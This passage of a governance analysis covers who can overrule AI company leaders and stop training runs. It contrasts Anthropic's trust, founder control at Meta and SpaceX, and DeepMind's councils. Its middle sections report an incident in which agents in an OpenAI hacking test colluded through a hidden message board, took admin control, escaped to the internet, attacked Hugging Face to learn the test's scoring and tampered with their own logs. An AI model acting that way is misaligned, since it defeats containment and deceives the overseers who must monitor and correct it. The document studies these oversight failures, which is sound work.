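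*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which grew out of that essay, found more protection in the charter than expected. It read the charter as making the Class T stock permanent unless the trust chose to convert it, and as preventing Anthropic from removing the holder's powers while the stock existed, though it said this reading "seems crazy". The reading may be consistent with the failsafe provisions if they work through the trust agreement instead of the charter. The charter defines the powers of the Class T stock, while the trust agreement governs the body that holds it. Shareholders could then change the rules for the trustees who vote the stock without changing the stock itself.

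Both essays predate the listing, as do reports that shareholders with 85% of the votes could override the trust. That figure may no longer apply. Even if it does, the rule would have a different effect now. It once required broad agreement among investors, but if it counts votes on general matters, nobody could now reach 85% without Founder LLC, and Founder LLC would need about 35 of the remaining 49.9 percentage points.

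Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as giving the founders a different route, in which they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The employees' role explains why Anthropic would create Class E shares, which carry no claim on profits and a vote on only a few matters. On this reading, the main threat to the trust's powers comes from employees rather than public shareholders, and the safety of those powers depends largely on what proportion of employees must support the founders.

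Employees would not necessarily vote with the founders. Many may have joined Anthropic because of its stated mission, and they know more about its models than outside investors do. They could refuse to weaken the trust if they thought the founders wanted to avoid a justified safety measure. But their managers report to the founders, many employees presumably own shares, and they would be choosing between people they work with every day and trustees most of them may never have met.

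In 2023, OpenAI's employees had no vote on the board's decision to fire Sam Altman, but they reversed it by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given its employees a formal share in a similar power. Open conflict would then be less chaotic, because there are rules for settling it. The trust would also need support inside the company before doing anything drastic, much as OpenAI's directors needed it.

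### A slow start and a changing membership

By late 2025, the trust had not fully used its power to appoint Anthropic's directors. According to Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, the trust could name three of the five directors by then but had named only one. That count looks too low, because Anthropic had credited the trust with choosing two directors: Jay Kreps, a technology executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

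There may have been good reasons for the delay. The trustees were part-time, suitable directors are hard to find, and a hasty choice could have done more harm than an empty seat. But the delay gave the directors whom the trust could not remove more influence than planned while Anthropic was growing quickly. A right to appoint a majority of the board is poor evidence of control until the appointees take their seats.

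Four of the five original trustees have left. They were Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures; and Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The fifth, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still the chair in late October 2026, when Lichtenberg listed four trustees and one empty seat. The other three trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October.

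Mowshowitz complains, based on this list, that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The prospectus names AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust is meant to have, but none of the four built a career in it. Stubbs comes closest to a technical reviewer because he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on national security.

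The trustees' main job is to choose directors, and a former central banker may be better than a specialist in neural networks at judging whether someone will stand up to a chief executive. Bernanke's reputation also does not depend on Anthropic. But the trustees have to know when a director is failing. If the board accepted a weak test of a dangerous model, the trustees would have to recognise that the test was weak, or know someone outside the company who could tell them. Filling the empty seat with a safety researcher would answer much of the criticism, with few drawbacks.

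In August 2026 a trustee took an executive post at Anthropic. Trustees have no financial stake while they serve, but the prospect of a well-paid job at the company could give them a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. One such move does not show that the trustee's earlier decisions were biased, since Anthropic may have hired someone it had come to trust. A waiting period between leaving the trust and joining the company would remove most of the doubt about trustees' independence.

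### What the trustees get to know

Trustees can do part of their job by giving advice, without removing anyone. In 2023, Anthropic hoped that directors would benefit from the trustees' knowledge as well as answer to them. Libnanews reports that under the final prospectus, the trust's role is to appoint directors and give advice. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, required the board to consult the trust before changing the policy. Anthropic has since changed the policy substantially.

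*The Filing*, a blog post on thesythesis.ai, says the trustees have a more specific right, to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. A blog post is weak evidence for this, but if Anthropic's own documents confirm it, the right would be valuable because it would let trustees without technical training get a second opinion that the company's managers had not commissioned.

A duty to consult the trustees shows only that they hear about a decision. They may have changed the board's mind, or they may just have received a finished document. Minutes recording an objection and the company's response would help show which happened. The same problem arose with the delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested, though its chair at least testified that the delays had happened.

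### The board's committees

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. When the company filed its October prospectus, KSL listed the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has relevant experience, because drug companies must test their products before selling them. But neither he nor Liddell is a specialist in AI safety, and Narasimhan also has a very large company to run.

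OpenAI's committee, by comparison, can halt releases, a power OpenAI confirmed in its memorandum with California's attorney general. Anthropic was never a nonprofit and did not have to make such an agreement. A board can normally change the duties of a committee it created, so the independence of Anthropic's committee depends on the directors and, through them, on the trust.

Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of its directors, so it does not need an independent committee for nominations and corporate governance. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a senior executive and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. Oddly, the power of an independent trust has allowed an executive to take a seat that the rules normally reserve for independent directors.

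The appointment does not give her control of the trust's choices. But nominating committees usually search for and assess candidates, and five part-time trustees could come to rely on the names the company gives them. Reed Hastings, as lead independent director, may act as a counterweight to the executives on the board, though the trust would have less need of a counterweight if it did its own searches.

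### Why give the founders votes as well?

Anthropic says the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI together, and The Straits Times notes that they have stayed united since. Investors who want faster growth cannot threaten to vote out the founders' directors, and a hostile buyer cannot acquire a majority of the general votes. Anthropic has long worried that authoritarian governments or other dangerous people could gain control of powerful AI, so it has its own reason to make takeovers difficult.

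The structure also resembles those of other technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founder control may have seemed the natural choice because other companies had it, though Anthropic may also have needed it. UA.News reports, however, that Anthropic described its combination of founder votes and a trust as having no direct precedent among public companies.

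These reasons explain protection from investors better than protection from the trust. The trust already shielded a majority of the board from shareholders. Giving the founders the other seats may prevent investors from using a minority of directors to pressure the rest, but it also removes people who might have their own reasons to question the founders. The trustees and the founders may also come to disagree, for example if the trustees want to slow down and the founders believe that falling behind would leave the most powerful models to less careful companies.

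TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that in November 2023 worried investors and clients asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the company could go through a crisis like OpenAI's, and he told them it could not. The trustees have to act through the directors, which makes a sudden dismissal less likely but does not rule it out.

Suppose the trustees lose confidence in Dario Amodei, and the directors they elected refuse to act. The trust removes those directors and elects others, who dismiss him that afternoon. The founders cannot use the Class F share to reinstate him or to remove the new directors. They could ask the employees to join them in overruling the trust, but a formal vote takes time to organise, and a listed company has to disclose a change of chief executive within four business days. By the time a vote was held, the share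 price would have reacted, and employees who wanted to follow Amodei elsewhere could have started to leave. The trustees would therefore need to have found a successor the researchers would work for, and to be ready to explain their reasons on the first day.

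## What checks exist where a founder or parent company holds the votes?

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no nonprofit or trust above the board that can replace directors to protect a mission. If a dispute about safety reaches the top of one of these companies, the people with most of the votes can settle it. DeepMind's founders foresaw this before they sold their company and spent years trying to prevent it.

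### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London laboratory, in 2014. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor quoted by the Oxford Martin School, said that Google's offer was not the best financially. He believed DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board, though he had no inside knowledge of the negotiations.

Before Google bought DeepMind, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to 9to5Google, which drew on an article in the magazine 1843. The contract barred Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and it gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI DeepMind might build. Outsiders never learned who sat on the board, though all three DeepMind founders were rumoured to be members.

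9to5Google seems to have been generous in thinking the contract gave DeepMind solid legal backing. The account of the contract relies on an unnamed person. By that account, the board's control began only with AGI, so someone would first have had to decide that a system qualified. After the sale, Google also owned DeepMind, the other party to the contract. OpenAI's nonprofit has a similar problem with its own contract, but two attorneys general can step in there.

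DeepMind had more visible success with a separate panel for its health projects, which first met in June 2016. Its members included the editor of The Lancet, and it was due to publish its findings every year. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* reports that Google dissolved the panel in 2019. Earlier the same month, Google had cancelled a new external council on AI after critics objected to some of its members.

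DeepMind's managers negotiated for a more independent legal structure. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal form that nonprofits use, according to Singh (2021), *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021, most likely because it had nothing to gain. In 2014 DeepMind could have sold itself to someone else, but by 2021 Alphabet owned it and supplied its money and computing power.

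Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review their work instead. According to Fudzilla (2021), this board reviewed new projects and products. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had moved to Google, sat on it, and DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was about to join.

By 2025 Google DeepMind had two internal councils. Ibrahim co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, and co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council. The February 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework listed both, along with a Google compliance council, among the bodies that could approve the company's response when a model reached a danger threshold. The two internal councils probably understand the models far better than an outside panel would. But their leaders work for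 the company, and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule the councils and Hassabis.

Unlike the chief executives of Meta and SpaceX, Pichai answers to people who can replace him. They are Alphabet's board and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together held a little over half of Alphabet's votes in 2025. Neither founder runs the company.

### Zuckerberg's votes at Meta

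Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, reports that on 1 April the company had about 2.2 billion Class A shares, with one vote each, and 342 million Class B shares, with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg controlled 99.8% of the Class B shares. That gave him 3.42 billion of 5.62 billion votes, or 60.8%, though he held about 13.5% of all the shares. If the shares he sold became Class A shares, he could sell nearly a third of his holding and still have a majority of the votes.

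Eleven of Meta's twelve director nominees in 2026 were independent by Nasdaq's standards. Meta's executives serve at the board's discretion, so the board can dismiss Zuckerberg. But all the directors face election every year, and Delaware law generally lets a shareholder with a majority of the votes remove directors elected this way before the annual meeting.

If Meta's directors ordered Zuckerberg to hold back a model and dismissed him for refusing, he could vote them out and elect others who would reappoint him. He would need only his own shares to do this, whereas Sam Altman needed the support of Microsoft and most of OpenAI's staff to get his job back. The directors' strongest option may be to resign together. A listed American company has to disclose when a director leaves over a disagreement, and employees and regulators would want to know what it was about.

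The directors would also have to find out about the danger. Meta's audit and privacy committee oversees the compliance of the company's generative AI products, as well as its accounts, tax policies, privacy programme and the wellbeing of young users. Meta created the committee in June 2025, and its three members met five times that year. A second committee, for risk and strategy, met twice. Meta relies on senior managers to identify the main risks and report the most significant ones to the board, so a director would probably hear about an alarming test result only if someone who works for Zuckerberg thought it important enough to report. None of the twelve directors' published biographies mentions research on AI safety.

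Other shareholders can do little more than object. In May 2026, Meta's outside investors proposed a report on the company's use of data for AI, an assessment of its chatbots' effects on data protection, and a move to one vote per share. Barchart (2026) reported that all the outside investors' proposals failed. Supporters of equal votes claimed that 88% of outside shareholders had backed the idea in 2025. Even if that is correct, shareholders other than Zuckerberg hold only 39.2% of the votes, so 88% of them would amount to about 34% of the total. Meta does not publish results by share class, which would show how often Zuckerberg outvotes everyone else, and its board called such disclosure unnecessary.

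If Meta's Class B shares ever lose their majority of the votes, its directors will move to staggered three-year terms, and only the board will be able to fill vacancies. These changes would make it hard for anyone to replace the directors, whom Mark Zuckerberg can now replace easily.

### xAI's short life as a benefit corporation

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. The Decoder explained at the time that Nevada law required the company to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, the company dropped that status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI.

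xAI made no announcement. An advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, later found the change in the state's records. A summary of CNBC's reporting on Dailymotion adds that xAI had never published an impact report, and that Musk's own lawyer was still calling it a PBC in court filings in May 2025. xAI thus seems to have ignored the duty to report and then removed it, which combines policy–practice decoupling with a rewritten rule. OpenAI also wanted looser obligations, but it had to bargain with two attorneys general over them. Nobody with comparable power stood in xAI's way.

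xAI then acquired X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. The Next Web (2026) put xAI's value in the second deal at about $250 billion and SpaceX's at $1 trillion. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both mergers as transactions "between entities under common control", meaning Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time.

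SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026. Its amended prospectus, *S-1/A#2*, puts Musk's share of the votes at 82.3%, down from about 85%, if the banks used their full option to buy extra shares. SpaceX (2026) announced that they had.

Musk would also keep control if he lost his majority of the total vote. Class B shareholders elect most of the directors by themselves, and the two classes elect the rest together. As long as Musk holds most of the Class B votes, he chooses most of the board, however many Class A shares SpaceX issues. Fortune (2026) quoted a letter in which fund overseers protested against the rule that only Class B shareholders can remove him. They wrote that, "as a mathematical matter", Musk would have to vote against himself to lose his job.

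### Who could say no?

| Company | Who could overrule the chief executive on safety | What they would know | Publicly known case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Pichai can overrule Hassabis; Alphabet's board can overrule Pichai; Page and Brin can replace the board | Pichai can ask for the councils' reviews; directors depend largely on managers' reports | None |
| Meta (April 2026) | The board, until Zuckerberg replaces it | What senior managers report to the board and two committees | None |
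| xAI (June 2026) | SpaceX's board could vote against Musk, but he elects the directors and they cannot dismiss him | Mainly what Musk and his staff tell them, about rockets and satellites as well as AI | None |

The last column is only weak evidence that nobody has ever objected, because companies have to disclose who holds their votes but not every argument over a model. The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee formally requested became public only because its chair had to testify. A chief executive may also drop a plan after one conversation with a director he respects, and no filing would record it.

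### Is one careful founder better than a board?

The best argument for founder control is that a founder can accept a loss for the sake of safety without asking investors. Meta had revenue of $201 billion and operating income of $83 billion in 2025, so it could afford to hold back a model for months. If the delay cost shareholders $10 billion, Zuckerberg would bear about $1.35 billion of it, and the other shareholders would bear the rest without being able to stop him. Anthropic's co-founders could make a similar case for Founder LLC, their voting company. A founder can also act immediately, without waiting for a divided board to agree.

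The clearest recent example of Zuckerberg defying investors is his decision to spend more on AI. The pension plan that proposed equal votes cited a fall in Meta's share price in October 2025, which cut the company's value by $214 billion after its AI spending alarmed investors. The following April, Meta's board was still telling shareholders about the growth of its AI infrastructure. Zuckerberg's votes protect whatever he decides, including a decision to slow down or a release that his own safety staff oppose.

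A founder who controls the votes still needs money. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 and another $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Fortune (2026) calculated that SpaceX had already committed more than three-quarters of the roughly $80 billion it expected from the listing, much of it to debt repayment. Musk has to pay his lenders even though they cannot vote him out, and a model earns nothing until it is released. Zuckerberg can be much more patient because his advertising business is very profitable.

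Investors have long argued about unequal voting rights, but mostly about their effect on returns. Meta's board cites studies finding that these structures do not hurt a company's performance and help its managers think long-term. Railpen's *Pre-declaration* (2026), a pension investor's statement on how it would vote at Meta, cites research finding that any early advantages fade rapidly. Neither set of studies shows whether a founder tests AI models properly.

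The case against founder control seems stronger than the case for it. Founder control helps only if the founder chooses caution when it would set the company back most, and keeps choosing it for years. If he misjudges a risk or changes his mind, nobody can correct him in time. A board that answers to impatient investors might overrule a careful founder, which would be worse, but directors can be protected from investors without giving the founder the power to replace them. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust at least attempt this. Alphabet has a little of this protection by accident, because its controlling shareholders and its chief executive are different people.

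### What five companies can show

Five companies are too few to show whether those with special structures behave more safely than the others. Suppose somebody ranks the five by how careful they are, and OpenAI and Anthropic, the two with special structures, take the top two places. That is the most favourable result possible for special structures. But there are ten ways to pick two companies out of five, so a random ranking would produce the same result one time in ten even if structure made no difference. This falls short of the usual standard of evidence in social science, which is one in twenty.

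The companies also chose their own structures. People who worry about AI are more likely to set up a trust, and more likely to test their models carefully whether or not they have one. DeepMind is the most helpful comparison because its founders wanted a special structure and failed to get it. It still set up safety councils and published a safety framework, which suggests that founders' beliefs or outside pressure can lead a company to take these steps without a trust or a nonprofit. But DeepMind also has a rich parent company, so it differs from Anthropic in more than its legal form.

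DeepMind's framework shows that a company can write down safety rules without having a mission-protecting body. xAI's missing reports show that a company may not account for its effect on society even when its legal form requires it to. Finding out whether a structure changes conduct would require comparing the same company's decisions before and after its structure changed, in cases where caution cost it real money. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have all changed their structures since 2024, but they keep most of the relevant decisions private.

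## Who inside a company can stop a training run or a release?

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of one decision not to stop a test, because the decision went wrong. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity on the company's research network. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face.

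A company's written safety policy mostly describes how a decision about a model goes up through an advisory group to the chief executive and the board. The advice of 27 June came from people low in the company's hierarchy, who had to judge a warning quickly.

### How a decision reaches OpenAI's board

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the teams that test a model put the results in a Capabilities Report and describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stricter conditions. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

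The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision. He also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. He can decide without the group, so it cannot block a decision by withholding its advice.

Under the framework, the group has no right to appeal to the board if the chief executive rejects its recommendation. But the board can reverse his decision, and the SSC can review decisions and demand reports. The SSC also gets "visibility into processes", but this does not require the company to tell it about every rejected recommendation. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's advice.

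The framework dates from April 2025, six months before the restructuring agreements confirmed that the SSC can halt a release. Under the two documents, the chief executive can release a model over his advisers' objections, but the committee can stop him if it finds out in time.

Most of these steps concern a release. But the framework also requires OpenAI to halt a model's development if the model crosses a "Critical" threshold, meaning it could cause severe harm in a way the world has not seen before. Development must stop until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. This rule depends on someone testing the model first, and OpenAI mainly tests models it plans to deploy. It tests a model earlier in development only if its staff think the model could already be dangerous.

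### Two signatures at Anthropic, several councils at Google DeepMind

Anthropic's policy of October 2024 gave more power to a single safety officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided with the chief executive whether a model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. If the two wanted to go ahead, they first had to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

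Because two people had to agree, the officer had something close to a veto, which OpenAI's advisory group lacks. But the officer at the time, Jared Kaplan, was a co-founder, so one founder was checking another. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and may have changed the officer's powers.

Google DeepMind relied on committees. Under its February 2025 framework, a model that had reached a danger threshold could go on general release only after a governance council had approved its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The framework did not specify which of the company's councils would make the final decision. A committee is harder to pressure than a single officer, but its members are also harder to hold responsible for what it approves.

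| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (October 2024) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group | The staff who write the capability and safeguards reports | The staff who write the safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive or his delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more internal councils |
| Who can overrule them | The board | The board, through its general authority over executives | Alphabet's chief executive |
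| Who must hear about it | The SSC has "visibility" and can demand reports | The board and the LTBT, before the company goes ahead | Possibly governments, if a serious public risk remains |

At all three companies, the people who decide whether to stop a training run or a release work for the company, and most of them answer to its chief executive. Anthropic had the strictest rule for informing the board, because it set a deadline for telling the directors. A deadline matters because directors who learn of decisions only by asking will miss the ones they have no reason to ask about.

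### What OpenAI's staff noticed before the attack

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It also let in three outside researchers, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment and read records of what the agents had done, mostly between 7 and 13 July. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Outsiders therefore know about the staff's decisions only from OpenAI.

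In mid-May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving messages for one another on an internal service, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. By 26 May some of them had also reached the internet without permission. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access around that time. In its accounts, OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom it told.

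The 27 June alert came from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Responders worked out that agents were using the internal service as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the test "was not required".

The agents continued for another week, until their traffic crashed the service late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board. The leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July but has not said who approved the restart.

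By 8 July the agents had internet access again and had set up a new message board. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it over the next few days, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part.

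Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and on 20 July they connected the company's agents to the attack. After establishing its scale, they reported regularly to executive leadership. Top executives may have heard about the earlier warnings before then, but OpenAI's accounts do not show it.

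### Why nobody stopped the test

Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI largely accepts this but says the signs are clearer in hindsight.

The on-call staff had a reasonable excuse, because a test of hacking ability produces activity that looks like hacking, and security teams mostly watch for outsiders breaking in. Once they had traced the activity to the company's own test, they probably thought that explained the alert. A researcher who studies how models misbehave might have been much more worried, because agents that should have been isolated were cooperating. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several kinds of specialist.

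The formal decision-making chain offered little help. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so nobody would have asked the advisory group to approve its launch. The framework can cover models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the group decides unclear cases, but someone has to refer them to it. OpenAI's description of the warnings before 8 July mentions on-call staff, responders and the leaders of incident response, but not the advisory group, the chief executive or the SSC.

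The safety process itself added to the danger. Under the framework, evaluators are to use a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, so that they can measure what it could do in the wrong hands. The agents in ExploitGym therefore ran with fewer safeguards than the products OpenAI sells, and the network they ran on failed to contain them.

OpenAI believes its current monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Earlier monitors of this kind existed, but OpenAI did not run them on these tests. Running them would have helped, but staff had already received an alert on 27 June, and the test continued.

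A newer rule addresses this problem more directly. When the monitoring system raises one of its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The activity that responders found on 27 June was real, so they would have had to pause the test under this rule if OpenAI had ranked the alert among the most severe, which it might not have done.

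OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that neither was clear in July. The decision of 27 June is a poor example of policy–practice decoupling, because OpenAI had no publicly known rule requiring staff to stop the test.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide risk management among three groups, an arrangement called the "three lines of defence". The people who run the business are responsible for the risks they create and control them day to day. Specialists in risk, security and compliance set standards for those people, monitor them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check whether the other two groups are doing their jobs. They take no part in running the business, and they report to the board instead of the executives.

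At OpenAI, the researchers who ran ExploitGym were responsible for the risk, and the security responders and the Safety Advisory Group were the specialists who should have challenged them. The audit role is harder to identify. The framework calls for regular internal and external assessments of security controls, but the reports go to OpenAI's leadership, so the board may have to ask to find out whether a report criticises the leadership.

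Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023) that AI developers should adopt this part of the model. Internal auditors could find risk controls that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and give whistleblowers someone to contact. The part-time directors on the SSC would find this help especially useful.

An auditor would not have been on call on 27 June and could not have stopped the test that day. But in the spring an auditor could have listed the company's riskiest tests and asked which of them the monitoring system covered. This would have revealed a gap before any agent exploited it. An auditor could also have checked whether anyone had acted on the late-May sighting. This is ordinary audit work and does not require predicting what an agent will do.

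Schuett recognised that auditing slows a company down, that executives can win over the auditors, and that auditing works only if the auditors can recognise bad practices. METR's investigation shows how demanding the work would be. The researchers had so many long records to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. About 7% of the records they evaluated were partly false because the agents under investigation had tampered with them. An auditor who relied on an agent's own log could also be misled.

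Even so, the case for internal audit seems strong, because it is cheap compared with a training run and addresses a failure that has already happened. It would work best if the auditors could take their findings straight to the SSC and if no one but the board could dismiss the head of audit.

### From an order to a stop

After OpenAI decided to stop the models behind the attack, it took nine days to find every copy, even though it had strong reason to hurry. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

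OpenAI has since worked on tools for stopping tests across the whole company. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's November safety plans, says OpenAI can now stop a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction. Stopping faster would have limited the damage in July but made no difference in June, when nobody gave the instruction. The report also describes a system that automatically stops the work if a model in training reaches the internet, which may matter more because nobody has to judge whether the alert is serious enough.

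### The pauses of August and September

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then let work resume one job at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a larger pause. For two weeks, the company had suspended reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

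OpenAI reported that these measures brought great costs and delays to its research, and estimated that the expanded monitoring would use computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work required. The restrictions also bound the researchers, who could not continue their work until they met the new requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, on the length of the wait: "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads."

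OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the attack and because of Astra, a model it was preparing for release. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. The framework requires a halt at that level, so an existing rule may have required part of the pause, but OpenAI had not yet determined that Astra had crossed the threshold. When it announced the pause, OpenAI cited no rule that required it and named no person or committee that had made the decision.

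OpenAI also let some work on Astra continue if it met the new security standards. The company could argue that those standards were the safeguards it had to specify before continuing development. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had promised to update its framework before any model became this dangerous, but improvised the safeguards instead. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the rewriting was under way. The pause therefore looks like a choice by executives that followed the rule's purpose while they were still rewriting the rule.

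The company restarted its largest run on 28 August. It had said it wanted more evidence first that its models behaved as intended, but the August announcement set no standard for how much was enough. A decision to restart may deserve more scrutiny than a decision to pause, because by then the pressure to catch up has grown and public attention has usually moved on. The restart on 7 July followed an incomplete repair and came four days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

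Anthropic paused some work too. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. The decision was probably voluntary, because in February Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It is unclear whether the board's safety and risk committee or the trustees took part.

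OpenAI paused again in September. Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission. OpenAI stopped that run and then suspended other work in which its most capable models used tools. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run. OpenAI was still writing the framework for this documentation, so it was not the basis for the pause.

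Also on 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* confirmed in November that the company had held the model back.

An existing rule could have led to this result. The framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases a model with dangerous cybersecurity skills. One way to meet this requirement is to show that the model consistently follows instructions, which would be difficult for a model that exceeded its authority in tests. The advisory group may therefore have recommended against release, and the chief executive may have agreed. The SSC could also have halted the release, or executives may have cancelled it before either body had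 to act.

These decisions show that a leading AI company can stop training and withhold a product while its rivals continue. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of this than the summer pauses, because the company acted on its own tests and held back a product that had a planned release date. The pauses followed a public embarrassment that gave OpenAI several reasons to be seen to act. But if executives were free to choose these pauses, they are also free to end them or to decide differently next time.

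### What did the boards do?

OpenAI wrote that the investigation and the repairs had gone through its "established safety governance processes". It described the roles of the advisory group and the SSC but did not attribute any particular decision to either. Zico Kolter disclosed two formal delays in court, but he testified before any of these pauses, so his testimony cannot show what either body decided about them.

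OpenAI's November plans include a safety review between the stages of a model's development. Staff "may" take the results to the advisory group, and the SSC oversees the process. If staff can choose whether to consult the group, a problem they fail to recognise might again not be passed on, as happened in June.

The SSC may have pressed for the pauses in private, which would be the best evidence so far that the nonprofit can restrain the company. Executives may just as well have decided on their own and told the committee afterwards. OpenAI could settle much of this without revealing anything technical by publishing when the committee learned of the June alert and the July and August restarts, and whether it approved the August restart before the run began.

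## Do the companies do what their policies say?

Companies publish little about individual safety decisions, so researchers have mostly compared companies' promises with their voluntary disclosures. One set of promises useful for this dates from 2023, when 15 AI companies signed eight voluntary White House commitments on safety, security and public trust. Apple signed in 2024. Among other things, the companies agreed to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, protect unreleased models from theft, and report publicly on what their models could do.

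### What 16 companies could show

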